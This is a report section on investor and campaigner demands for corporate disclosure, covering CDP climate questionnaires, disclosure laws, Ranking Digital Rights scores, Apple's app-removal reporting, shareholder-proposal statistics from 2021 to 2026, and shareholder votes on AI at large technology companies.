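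In *Why disclose environmental data?*, CDP advertises a 7–10% reduction in direct emissions within two years of a company disclosing at an investor's request. Any figure of this kind has the same problem as with the letters, because a company that is about to close its coal plants has good news to report and so a strong reason to start disclosing. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a high-emission factory that keeps running under its new owner.

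Matisoff's *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?* (2011) avoided the second problem by following individual plants instead of whole companies. It compared plants covered by CDP, and plants covered by American states' compulsory carbon reporting programmes, with similar plants covered by neither. It found no effect from CDP or the state programmes on emissions, emissions per unit of output, or output. The study covered CDP's early years, when the answers were least useful, so it does not refute Cohen and colleagues. But it gives reason not to treat a fall in reported emissions as proof that the questions caused it, and not to assume that compulsory disclosure changes behaviour.

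There is also disagreement about what investors do with the answers. Other finance researchers found that climate-conscious institutions reduced their portfolios' emissions mostly by shifting money away from heavy emitters, and found little sign that they pressed those companies to change. If that is right, the answers help investors protect themselves more than they help the climate. This distinction matters for safety information because an investor who reads an alarming answer can simply sell the shares, which protects the investor but leaves the company to carry on as before with a different shareholder.

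### From questionnaire to law, and part of the way back

Governments took a long time to require what CDP had been asking for. In 2010 the SEC explained in guidance that its existing rules could already require companies to report serious climate risks, but it did not require any standard set of figures.

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) because regulators worried that investors were mispricing climate risk. In June 2017, a month after the Exxon vote, the task force recommended that companies report on their governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, and test their strategy against a scenario of two degrees of warming or less. These recommendations were also voluntary, but CDP rearranged its climate questionnaire to match them the following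 year, so thousands of companies began answering TCFD questions.

CDP contributed more directly to the standards that followed. Since 2007 it had hosted the Climate Disclosure Standards Board, a group that worked out how to include climate information in ordinary company reports. In January 2022 that group merged into the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules used in most of the world outside the United States. The foundation had just created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which in June 2023 issued IFRS S2, a climate standard based on the TCFD's recommendations.

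By then the standards were also influencing CDP, which now aligns its questionnaire with IFRS S2 so that companies can prepare one set of answers for both. CDP's questions had given companies nearly two decades of practice and given standard-setters evidence that companies could collect the data, which made it harder to argue that the task was impossible. Saying that the questions became the law, however, would overstate their influence.

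IFRS S2 is not binding until a government adopts it. By 2025, more than thirty jurisdictions had adopted it or were preparing to, and Australia began requiring large companies to report under a version of it in January 2025. Britain had already made TCFD-style reporting compulsory for its largest companies. BP's board cited such rules when it tried to revoke the company's 2015 resolution.

In the United States, the federal climate disclosure rule never took effect. The SEC adopted it in March 2024, after dropping a plan to cover emissions from suppliers and customers. The rule would have required listed companies to report material climate risks, and the larger ones to report their own emissions where these were material. Business groups and Republican-led states sued, and within a month the SEC suspended the rule until the courts had decided. After the change of administration, the SEC stopped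 defending the rule, and in May 2026 it proposed to rescind it.

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions, and the state's regulator set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks, following the TCFD or a successor. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked SB 261 while it considered a challenge from business groups, but it let SB 253 go ahead. Both laws cover privately held companies, which have no public shareholders to file resolutions and can ignore questionnaires.

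The European Union adopted the most far-reaching disclosure rules and has since cut them back the most. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, would eventually have applied to about 50,000 companies. In early 2026, after complaints about cost and competitiveness, the EU limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This excludes most of those 50,000 but still covers the biggest companies, whose emissions matter most to investors.

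CDP's questionnaire has so far held up better than some of the laws that were supposed to replace it. The number of companies answering fell by only about 3% in 2025, when the SEC abandoned its climate disclosure rule and the EU began dismantling much of its own. Companies had already built their reporting systems, and their customers were still asking for the data. But companies that stopped answering or never started broke no rule, and in most of the United States nobody can now make them answer.

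## Human rights rankings and resolutions at technology companies

Human rights have no standard unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so comparing companies on them means turning broad principles into questions with fairly definite answers. Ranking Digital Rights, a research and advocacy group that began in 2013, has done this for large internet and telecom companies since 2015. Unlike CDP, which relies on companies to fill in its questionnaire, it looks for the answers in documents that companies have already published, so a company can't avoid a score by not responding.

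### How Ranking Digital Rights scores a company

Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* lists 58 indicators under the headings of governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Together, the indicators contain more than 300 smaller questions. The questions derive from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Guiding Principles, which since 2011 have set out what companies should do to avoid harming people's rights. For example, the group expects companies to be open about censorship on behalf of governments, so one indicator covers whether a company publishes figures on the government demands it receives to restrict content and on how many it obeys.

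A company gets 100 points for each question it answers in full in its public documents, 50 for a partial answer and none if researchers find no answer. Its score on an indicator is the average for the questions that apply, so a company that answers one question fully, one partly and one not at all scores 50%. Its overall score is the average across indicators.

Two teams of researchers check the answers, and companies can comment on their draft results. But Ranking Digital Rights changes a score only if the company can point to a public document, and it doesn't count anything that appears after a cutoff date. This lets anyone check a score against the documents. The drawback is that a company can get full marks for a policy it doesn't follow, and none for a good practice it has never written about.

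X, formerly Twitter, shows how far a company's score can be from its conduct. Its score fell 14.6 points between the 2022 and 2025 indexes, the largest fall in the ranking's history. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) links the fall to X's move into private ownership and the elimination of its human rights team. X had also stopped publishing its regular figures on government demands, and resumed in September 2024, just after the cutoff. It still scored 40%, well ahead of Samsung on 28% and Amazon on 27%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. X presumably still had more policies on its website than they did.

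Microsoft came first in Ranking Digital Rights' 2025 ranking with 50%, followed by Alphabet, Google's parent company, with 49% and Meta with 47%. In 2018 Microsoft scored 61%, Facebook 55% and Apple 44%, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Companies Have More Work to Do on Privacy, Freedom of Expression* (2018). Microsoft's 11-point drop does not show that it became more secretive, because Ranking Digital Rights added harder questions about algorithms and targeted advertising in 2020. To measure change, the group compares companies only on questions that appear in both editions. Its *Score changes since 2022* (2025) shows that ten of 13 companies improved on those questions between 2022 and 2025, though the scores of most of the American companies barely changed.

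### What companies changed after a bad score

Some companies responded quickly to the first index. Facebook had lost points for not making clear which services its report on government requests covered, and it soon added a list of them, according to New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights*. Microsoft published its first figures on requests to remove content. Twitter began reporting some data on how it enforced its own rules, which the index had criticised companies for withholding. These changes were small, and companies could make them without admitting anything embarrassing.

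After each index, Access Now, a digital rights group, writes to the companies to ask for specific improvements. Twelve of the 16 companies in the first index replied (Ranking Digital Rights, *Companies Respond to RDR's 2015 Corporate Accountability Index*). After the 2019 index, Access Now got public replies from 10 of 24. By 20 October 2025, only two of 14 companies, Meta and Microsoft, had replied that year (Access Now, *Taking stock of Big Tech*, 2025). A few more may have answered later, but companies feel less need to reply than they did ten years ago.

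The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the largest recent gains, publishing much more about how their boards oversee privacy and free expression. Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) attributes this to a regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors, so the ranking itself may have contributed little. The companies improved their scores by answering easier questions, but all three still said nothing about the Chinese government's demands for censorship and user data, the subject that matters most to many of their users. An average score can hide such selective disclosure, so anyone designing a scorecard for AI developers should publish the answers to the hardest questions separately.

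Two other rankings deal mainly with how companies treat workers and communities. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores companies in industries such as mining, clothing and electronics. It also scores how they respond to serious allegations of abuse, so a company with good policies can still lose points over what happens at its factories. In 2020, nearly half of the companies it assessed scored zero on the questions about whether they look for and deal with human rights risks. Its publisher, the World Benchmarking Alliance, scored 2,000 companies on a shorter set of social questions in 2024, and about 90% earned less than half the points. The Alliance shows companies their draft results, and those that do not take part lose the right to appeal, according to its *Company engagement process*.

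KnowTheChain looks only at forced labour in supply chains. In its 2022–23 ranking of 60 electronics and technology companies, the average score was 14 out of 100. A low average is hard to interpret because it depends on how demanding the questions are. The rankings are more useful for showing when one company publishes information that its competitors say they cannot publish.

### Apple and the removal of apps in China

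Apple did poorly on freedom of expression in the 2019 index, and Access Now wrote to the company that October asking it to commit to respecting that right. The consumer group SumOfUs, now called Ekō, had already filed a shareholder proposal on the same subject. Apple had removed many apps from its Chinese store at the government's request, including VPN apps, which people use to get around internet censorship.

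The proposal asked Apple to report every year on its policies on free expression and access to information, including whether it had publicly committed to free expression as a human right. The report would also cover who oversaw those policies and what Apple had done in response to government demands likely to limit free expression or access to information. Apple asked SEC staff to let it omit the proposal from its proxy statement, arguing that shareholders had voted on the subject in 2016 and 2018 and shown too little interest. The 2018 proposal, for a human rights committee on the board, had won 5.6% of the vote, just under the 6% that SEC rules then required to resubmit a subject after two votes.

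SumOfUs answered in *Request by Apple Inc. to omit proposal submitted by Lisa Lindsley* (2019) that the 2016 proposal had been about operating in risky countries generally. It also argued that its own proposal was not really about human rights, which was an odd position for a human rights campaign. The proposal stayed on the ballot.

The proposal won 40.6% of the vote on 26 February 2020. Both ISS and Glass Lewis had recommended it (SumOfUs, 2020). Their support probably explains part of the jump from 5.6%. The request was also milder, since Apple could have met it without changing how its board worked. Two weeks before the meeting, Apple had told Access Now that it "always will consider freedom of expression a fundamental human right" (Access Now, *A bite of the Apple*, 2020). Analysts told Reuters that the vote was large enough to push Apple to respond (South China Morning Post, *Apple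 vote sounds 'warning' over China app takedowns*, 2020).

Apple published a human rights policy in early September, just before the deadline for filing proposals for the next meeting. *Our Commitment to Human Rights* (2020) commits Apple to freedom of information and expression, privacy, and the rights of employees and suppliers' workers. Apple said it based its approach on the UN Guiding Principles. It promised to follow the higher standard where national law and international standards differ, but said that where they conflict it would "respect national law while seeking to respect the principles of internationally recognized human rights". This wording allows Apple to continue removing apps in China.

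Apple wrote on the last page of its new human rights policy that its board oversaw the policy and its general counsel would supervise its implementation, though McGregor (2020) reported in *Apple introduces new human rights policy after criticism of censorship in China* that the policy did not mention oversight. Readers could not tell from the policy what the board or the general counsel would do if a government demanded the removal of a news app.

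In *Apple adopts landmark new human rights policy following shareholder pressure*, SumOfUs accepted that Apple had met the first part of its request. SumOfUs then filed a second proposal about the rest. Apple again asked SEC staff for permission to exclude the proposal, this time arguing that it had substantially implemented the request, and cited eleven of its own documents as evidence.

SumOfUs (2020) reviewed them and found mostly material on privacy, suppliers and workplace conduct. Apple's transparency report gave the number of apps removed but only vague reasons. For China, Apple wrote that the requests mostly concerned pornography, illegal content and apps without a government licence. Google had been much more specific about one group of Chinese requests. It reported that police had asked it to remove 1,471 YouTube links that allegedly concerned a Uyghur separatist movement, and that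 it had removed 38, age-restricted 200 and taken no action on the rest.

SEC staff sided with Apple on 17 December 2020 and sent no letter explaining the decision, according to the SEC's *Shareholder Proposal No-Action Responses* (2021). The policy that Apple had adopted after the vote therefore helped it keep the follow-up question off the ballot. An AI developer could use a general safety policy in the same way.

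In 2021 Azzad Asset Management, an American investment firm, filed a narrower proposal asking Apple to publish the number and categories of apps it removed in response to government requests, or in anticipation of them. This time SEC staff refused to let Apple leave the proposal out of its proxy statement (SEC, 2021). It won 31.73% of the vote, according to PRI's *APPLE INC*, nine points less than the 2020 proposal. When the investors filed it again, Apple agreed to publish more, and they withdrew it. According to *Apple Commits to App Store Transparency Improvements*, by Open MIC, a co-filer, Apple agreed to start publishing within the year the number of apps it removed or rejected, broken down by reason.

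Apple has since published these figures annually, and they show changes that a general human rights policy would not have revealed. Apple removed 12 apps at the Russian government's demand in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 1,213 such removals for Russia, out of 2,045 worldwide. The Chinese figure fell from 1,307 in 2024 to 196 in 2025. Most of the 2024 removals in China involved games without the required licence.

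The investors got most of what they wanted by asking for a number, but Apple could still decide what to count. Its table of government removals covers only demands, whereas Azzad had also asked about removals made in anticipation of them, so Apple need not list an app it takes down before an official asks. AppleCensorship, a campaign group that tracks removals itself, also complains in *Taken Down* that Apple refuses to name the apps.

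### Impact assessments and Meta's India summary

A human rights impact assessment is an investigation into how a company's products or operations could harm people's rights, how serious the harm could be and what the company should do about it. Companies often hire outside consultants or lawyers, who interview the people affected. A full report can be more embarrassing for the company than a policy or a table of figures, and it can contain much more because outsiders choose what to look for.

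Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have asked for independent assessments of targeted advertising. At Alphabet, a proposal covering AI-driven advertising won 14.29% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices at Alphabet*. Both companies have dual-class shares, and Alphabet's founders control slightly more than half of its votes. If the founders opposed the proposal, it won close to 30% of the remaining votes, which is respectable but gave the board no strong reason to agree.

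Alphabet has published little of this kind. The filers pointed to its 2019 summary of an outside assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities' faces, a very small product compared with its advertising business. Google later commissioned a civil rights audit that looked at how it moderated its advertising platforms. That made Alphabet the only company in the 2025 ranking to disclose any assessment of targeted advertising, though researchers couldn't tell whether the audit was part of a regular process.

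Meta has released more. In 2018 it published the consultancy BSR's full assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which found that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Meta also hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its role in India, its largest market by number of users. Human rights groups suspected Meta of delaying that report, and in January 2022 they publicly called for its release.

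That July, Meta instead published a summary of a few pages in its first annual human rights report. Meta acknowledged that its platforms could be connected to hatred that incites violence, and attributed the risk to other people's use of them. It also wrote that the assessment had not examined whether its moderation in India was politically biased. Such bias was one of the most serious accusations against the company, after reports that it had spared governing-party politicians from moderation. Meta described measures it had taken but did not publish Foley Hoag's full findings or recommendations. Critics accused it of whitewashing the findings.

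The UN Guiding Principles allow companies to withhold details that would endanger the people affected or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. Someone who told the lawyers about mob violence in India might have had good reason to fear being identified. But Meta could have removed names and still published the recommendations. Two months later it did publish another sensitive report in full, BSR's review of its conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, which found that Meta had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Outsiders can't tell whether the full India report was worse for Meta than the summary, or by how much.

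Dangerous-capability tests raise much the same problem. A request for "an assessment" lets the company decide what to withhold. Filers could instead ask that the assessors write the public version and state what kinds of material the company made them remove.

Asking only whether a company carries out human rights assessments is no longer very informative. Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) reports that, for the first time, all 12 telecom companies in the index disclosed some form of assessment, but the depth of disclosure varied widely. The big operators had become less open since 2022 about government censorship demands and network shutdowns.

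### Compulsory statements under the UK Modern Slavery Act

Since 2015 the UK Modern Slavery Act has required businesses operating in Britain with an annual turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement every year on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage.

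The law is much less strict about content. It suggests subjects a company may cover, such as its policies, risks and staff training, but does not require any of them. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. If a company publishes nothing, the government can ask a court to order it to comply, but after five years of reporting no minister had done so.

An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that over a third of the companies covered were not complying. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting in Britain, published a study with Lancaster University and the anti-slavery commissioner. It found that about one in ten of the 100 large listed companies studied had no statement. Only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read, and most gave no measures for judging whether the company's efforts were working.

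Even large listed companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, responded to the duty by publishing many documents that contained not much information. Apple's shareholders had no legal right to the figures on app removals, but they got more useful information because they had specified the figures they wanted.

A law can also require companies to do something before they report on it. Since 2017, a French law has required large companies to identify human rights risks and act on them. The French telecom company Orange scored well on governance in an earlier index, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Governance* connects this to the law. Although Orange is only one company and also belonged to an industry group that promotes such practices, its scores were high on the subjects the law covered and noticeably lower on the rest.

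## How often the demands succeed

Success rates for such demands differ enormously depending on whether "success" means that the proposal reached a vote, that it won a majority, that the filer withdrew it in return for a concession, that the company published the information, or that the company changed its conduct. In the first half of 2026, 59% of environmental and social proposals at US companies reached a vote and filers withdrew 20%, but none won a majority. Companies' responses don't always follow the vote. Apple had a human rights policy within months of a shareholder proposal failing in 2020, while Exxon responded to a majority vote in 2017 with a report that left much of the question unanswered. Nobody counts publication or changed conduct across the whole market, so the evidence on those comes from studies of particular groups of companies.

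### Votes, majorities and withdrawals since 2021

Support for environmental and social proposals peaked in 2021. In *2021 Annual Corporate Governance Review*, Orowitz, Rosati and Kumar (2021) counted 158 such proposals that went to a vote that season and 33 that won a majority, the most on record at the time. The other 2021 figures below come from The Conference Board's *Are Companies and Shareholders Heading for a Collision on E&S Shareholder Proposals?* (2021), and those for 2024 to 2026 come from the proxy adviser ISS, as reported by Mishra (2026) in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*.

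| Environmental and social proposals, to 30 June | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 348 | 605 | 482 | 275 |
| Reached a vote | 158 (45%) | 389 (64%) | 239 (50%) | 162 (59%) |
| Withdrawn by the filer | 35% | – | 132 (27%) | 54 (20%) |
| Left out by the company | 20% | – | 111 (23%) | 59 (21%) |
| Average support | about 34% | 15.5% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Won a majority | 33 | – | 5 | 0 |

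Counts of shareholder proposals depend on who compiles them. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) found 331 filings in 2026, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *2021 Proxy Season Review* (2021) found 408 in 2021. Sullivan & Cromwell warns that its data mostly miss proposals that filers withdrew before any announcement. Other estimates put the 2021 withdrawal rate as high as 49%.

The main changes are still too large to be explained by how proposals are counted. Filings kept growing for some time after support peaked, then fell by 55% in two years. About as many proposals reached a vote in 2026 as in 2021, but none won a majority, compared with 33 in 2021. The closest was a request that the homebuilder NVR report its greenhouse gas emissions, which got 47.1%.

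Average support fell partly because the mix of filers changed. Conservative groups that oppose corporate climate and diversity policies filed 37% of the environmental and social proposals in 2026, up from 24% the year before, according to Westcott. Their proposals averaged 1.6% of the vote. Mishra puts average support without them at 15.2%, slightly higher than in 2025. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) also finds a small rise, to 18.0%, with the conservative proposals excluded, though this is based on fewer than 100 proposals. So support for traditional proposals has probably stopped falling, at around half its 2021 level. Proposals about AI did worse, averaging 7.8%.

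The share of proposals that reach a vote is a poor measure of success. It was higher in 2026 than in 2021 largely because companies made fewer deals. Mishra suggests that companies expecting an easy win at the meeting saw less reason to negotiate. Companies had good reason to negotiate in 2021. After a proposal on climate lobbying won a majority at Chevron in 2020, more than half of the companies that received a similar one the next year agreed to report, according to *2021 Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2021).

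Withdrawals are a better measure but still a rough one. Filers also withdraw proposals because the company has found a technical defect, and most counts don't separate those cases from real agreements. Companies also evidently settle sometimes for reasons other than the threat of a high vote. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says it filed 26 proposals in 2026 and settled about half, though the ones on charitable giving that went to a vote got less than 1%.

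### Why support fell

One explanation is that the proposals got worse. Mishra and *What do shareholders propose?* (SquareWell Partners, 2026) both mention a growing number of prescriptive proposals, which tell a company what to do instead of asking what it is doing. Using a model of how filers and voters respond to each other, Liu, Pi and Wang (2026) similarly concluded that filers made too many big requests early in the decade and then moved to smaller ones that could win meaningful support. The 2026 results fit this fairly well. Many climate proposals became less demanding, and their average support rose from 12.1% to 18.2%.

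But support has also fallen sharply for a request that stayed the same. Larger US employers have to send the government a form, the EEO-1, that breaks down their staff by race, sex and type of job. Shareholders ask companies to publish it. In 2021 this request won 84% at DuPont, 86% at Union Pacific, and 41% at Charter Communications, where one shareholder owned more than a quarter of the stock. In 2026 it won 29% at AT&T and 23% at Fastenal, even though Fastenal's board did not oppose it. Both companies had published the form and then stopped, so the low support can't be due to shareholders already having the data. Five votes are a small sample, but the wording of the proposals can't easily explain the drop.

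Political pressure is a better explanation for the decline in support. President Trump issued executive orders against diversity programmes in 2025, and Republican state attorneys general have investigated climate alliances of banks, insurers and fund managers. Many of their members then left. Pressure on a few big managers can change average support substantially. Orowitz and colleagues found that BlackRock supported about 50% of US environmental proposals in 2021, up from 13% in 2020, and Vanguard about 47%, up from 21%. Some investors have since reduced their support, which Mishra attributes either to a reassessment of the proposals' merits or to fear of a political backlash. Outsiders will struggle to tell which, because a manager who fears politicians has good reason to say that the proposals got worse. The federal orders cannot have started the decline, because support had been falling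 since 2022.

Some investors may also think that companies now disclose enough. This is most plausible for the S&P 500, whose large companies receive most proposals and have improved their reporting the most. If so, support has fallen partly because earlier demands succeeded, and the companies that still receive proposals are either resisting disclosure or being asked for more than they already disclose.

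Proxy advisers also began backing fewer environmental and social proposals. Excluding conservative proposals, ISS backed 72% in 2021, 55% in 2024 and 13% in 2025, while Glass Lewis backed 65%, 41% and 32% (Alliance Advisors, *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, 2025). The two firms judged much the same proposals in 2025, so a decline in quality cannot explain most of ISS's sudden change. Mishra, who runs communications for the ISS group, does not list the firm's recommendations among the causes of falling shareholder support.

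But ISS's change came too late to explain most of the fall. Excluding the conservative proposals, average support fell from 19.7% in 2024 to 14.8% in 2025. Even if ISS caused that whole drop, it would account for only about a quarter of the decline since 2021. ISS also still backed nearly every proposal on political spending in 2026, yet these averaged 32% support, compared with 48% for proposals on political contributions in 2021. Most likely, big investors began rejecting more proposals in 2022, partly on the merits and partly for political reasons, and ISS's change lowered support further in 2025.

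Filings fell for somewhat different reasons. As You Sow, a campaign group that files many proposals, told Westcott that filers had moved to private talks because of stricter SEC guidance and the growing political divide.

### What companies publish after a request

Campaigners had one of their clearest successes with the same EEO-1 form. In the summer of 2020, after protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the New York City Comptroller wrote to 67 of the largest US companies whose chief executives had made statements supporting racial equality, and asked them to publish the form. Only 14 companies in the S&P 100 did so at the time. By the following April, 62 did or had promised to, according to Westcott's 2021 review. The fund manager Calvert ran a similar campaign and got agreement from 32 of 82 companies, or 39%. The two groups of companies probably overlap, so the campaigns' results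 can't be added together.

This was about as easy as a disclosure request gets. The companies had already filled in the form, all using the same categories, and a refusal would have looked bad after their chief executives' recent statements. State Street, one of the largest fund managers, had also announced that from 2022 it would vote against certain directors at companies that did not publish. An AI developer would find it similarly hard to withhold a document that it already has to give a government, provided the document contains nothing dangerous.

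It was also easy to undo, as AT&T and Fastenal have shown. The agency that collects the form has proposed abolishing it. If it does, companies would have to choose to gather the data as well as publish it.

In *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) followed 265 large US companies from 2010 to 2016. They used the companies' answers to CDP to count how many of three kinds of climate risk (regulatory, physical and other) each one reported. They tested whether a company reported more kinds in the year after it received environmental shareholder proposals, controlling for its size, its finances and the general trend.

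Each extra proposal was associated with an increase of about 0.1 on this scale of zero to three. If ten companies each received one more proposal, about one of them would report one more kind of risk. The average company already scored 2.2, so the increase was about 4.6%. That is small, but a proposal costs little to file, and most of these proposals had lost their votes. Proposals from institutions seemed to work better than those from individuals, unions and religious groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

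The study also found that share prices rose by about 1% more than expected in the 21 trading days around such a disclosure. Campaigners can cite this against boards that say openness harms shareholders. But these companies chose to disclose, and a company with something terrible to report might have kept quiet, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen to that company's shares if it disclosed.

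A company that reports all three kinds of risk may still say very little about any of them. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied this problem in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, using data on 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they compared the share of environmental impacts it disclosed with the same share weighted by the damage each impact caused. If a company reports eight of its ten pollutants, but the other two cause half of the damage, it has disclosed 80% of its pollutants and only 50% of the damage. The 30-point gap measures how selective its disclosure was.

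One study found that more damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to global norms. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to press AI developers, since the biggest ones get plenty of scrutiny. But the study could detect selective disclosure only because outsiders can estimate the damage a company does without its help. Nobody can yet estimate the results of an AI developer's internal safety tests this way, so a developer that disclosed selectively would be much harder to catch.

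### Whether companies change what they do

*Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) reports the best-known success rate for private talks. It uses a large private database of one investor's talks with US companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. About 18% of the talks succeeded. Share prices rose after the successes and did not move after the failures, so the requests do not seem to have cost shareholders anything.

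That rate is close to the response rate for CDP's letters, which one in five companies answer. The two are not directly comparable, because CDP counts a completed questionnaire, whereas the goal of these talks could also be a change in how the company was run.

Shareholder proposals can apparently also change companies, even when they lose. Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues*, sorted 2,665 proposals by whether the issue was financially material, meaning likely to affect the profits of a company in that industry. Of these, 58% concerned immaterial issues. Companies improved on the issue raised after both kinds of proposal, although almost none of the proposals had won a majority. The companies' market value tended to rise after proposals on material issues and to fall after proposals on immaterial ones.

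Their explanation for the improvement on immaterial issues is partly that some companies seemed to be drawing attention away from poor performance on issues that mattered more. An AI developer may therefore give a filer a generous answer about something peripheral, then use that answer to look open. "Material" here means material to investors, so a danger that falls mostly on the public could be immaterial and still be the most important thing to ask about.

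A more recent study by Mazza and Levasseur matched companies that had faced nearly 500 proposal campaigns between 2010 and 2020 with similar companies that had faced none. Callaway Climate Insights' *Shareholder proposals benefit ESG scores, but there's a catch* reports that the companies with proposals had better environmental, social and governance scores afterwards. Such scores usually depend partly on what companies publish, so a higher score could reflect better reporting, better conduct or both.

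### Why success rates mislead

All these figures have the same weakness as CDP's figures for its letters, because activists choose whom to ask. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies are about to publish a safety report anyway, and a letter from an investor would persuade one in four of the other 80. The investor has time to write 20 letters.

If the investor picks companies that look promising, it might send 12 of its 20 letters to companies that were ready to publish and 8 to reluctant ones. If the 12 ready companies and two of the reluctant ones then publish, the success rate is 70%, compared with 10% among the 80 companies that got no letter. The letters changed the behaviour of only two companies, but comparing these rates makes them seem much more effective.

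| Who gets the 20 letters | Publish after a letter | Publish without one | Companies the letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ready, 8 reluctant | 70% | 10% | 2 |
| Chosen at random (4 ready, 16 reluctant) | 40% | 20% | 4 |
| 20 reluctant | 25% | 25% | 5 |

An investor who writes only to reluctant companies achieves the most, but seems to achieve nothing when those companies are compared with the ones that received no letter. The comparison is fair only if the investor chooses recipients at random, because both groups then contain the same proportion of companies that were going to publish anyway.

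Activists are tempted to target companies that are likely to agree, because their clients and donors like to hear about wins. The New York City Comptroller wrote to companies that had just made public commitments. Dimson and colleagues found that talks were more likely to succeed with companies that had a reputation to protect and the capacity to change, so an investor could raise its success rate by choosing such companies. Matching companies, as Mazza and Levasseur did, helps control for differences that researchers can observe, such as size and industry, but does little to control for a company's private willingness to agree.

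Flammer and colleagues tried to reduce this selection problem by looking at waves, in which one shareholder sends the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. A shareholder filing across a whole portfolio presumably pays less attention to which companies are about to give in. The effect in waves was about 0.35 on the scale of zero to three, more than three times the main result. If selection had been inflating the main result, the effect in waves should have been smaller.

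One possible reason is that single proposals tend to go to stubborn companies, as in the last row of the table, which would make asking look less effective than it is. Another is that waves apply more pressure, since institutions start most of them and coordinated campaigns get more attention. Filers also still choose which companies a wave includes. The larger figure is much less precise, so it would be unwise to quote it as the true effect. But it suggests that selection can distort success rates in either direction, and that the small effect in the main result did not arise only because activists picked easy targets.

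There are too few frontier AI developers to form a comparison group, so none of these methods will work well for them. Anyone who wants to know whether a request worked will have to compare what the developer published before and after it, and check whether a new law, a competitor's disclosure or a public incident could have caused the same change.

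## Shareholder votes on AI at large technology companies, 2023 to 2026

Shareholders at Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have voted on AI proposals since December 2023 and rejected all of them. OpenAI had no public shareholders in those years, and neither did Anthropic until November 2026, so filers submitted their proposals to listed companies that build their own models or finance other developers.

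### The first votes

The investment firm Arjuna Capital brought a proposal on AI-generated misinformation to Microsoft's shareholder meeting on 7 December 2023. Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist and a long-time Microsoft shareholder, presented it and accused the company of rushing the technology out without proper guardrails. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the proposal received 21% support.

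Index funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, asked Apple to report on how it used AI and on any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple wanted to leave the proposal off the ballot, but the SEC refused to allow this, which made it harder for other companies to exclude such proposals. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote in February 2024. A similar proposal at Netflix won 43.3% that June, a year after Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike partly over AI.

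Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō then took the misinformation proposal to Meta and Alphabet. They asked each company for an annual report on the risks to its business and "to public welfare" from its role in spreading or generating false information with AI. The report would also cover how the company planned to address the harm and measure whether its efforts worked. The founders' votes guaranteed the proposal's defeat at both companies. But according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), it won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet.

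Microsoft's shareholders rejected three more AI proposals in December 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. In one, the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, asked for an annual report on the risks from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and training AI. It won 36.19% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, far more than the percent or two that proposals from conservative groups usually get. It could draw votes from investors worried about copyright lawsuits as well as those worried about surveillance.

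Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

### What the filers asked for

| Subject | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Report on risks and remedies, or an outside assessment | Microsoft 21% (2023); Alphabet 9.3% (2026) |
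| Company's own use of AI | Report on uses and ethical guidelines | Apple 37.5%, Netflix 43.3% (2024) |
| Training data | Annual report on improper use of outside data | Microsoft 36.2% (2024), 13.4% (2025); Alphabet 12.4% (2025), 12.3% (2026); Meta 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| Data centres and emissions | Report on how AI affects climate targets | Amazon 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026); Alphabet 7.4%, Meta 6.9% (2026) |
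| Misuse by customers | Report on whether human rights checks work | Microsoft 26.3% (2025) |
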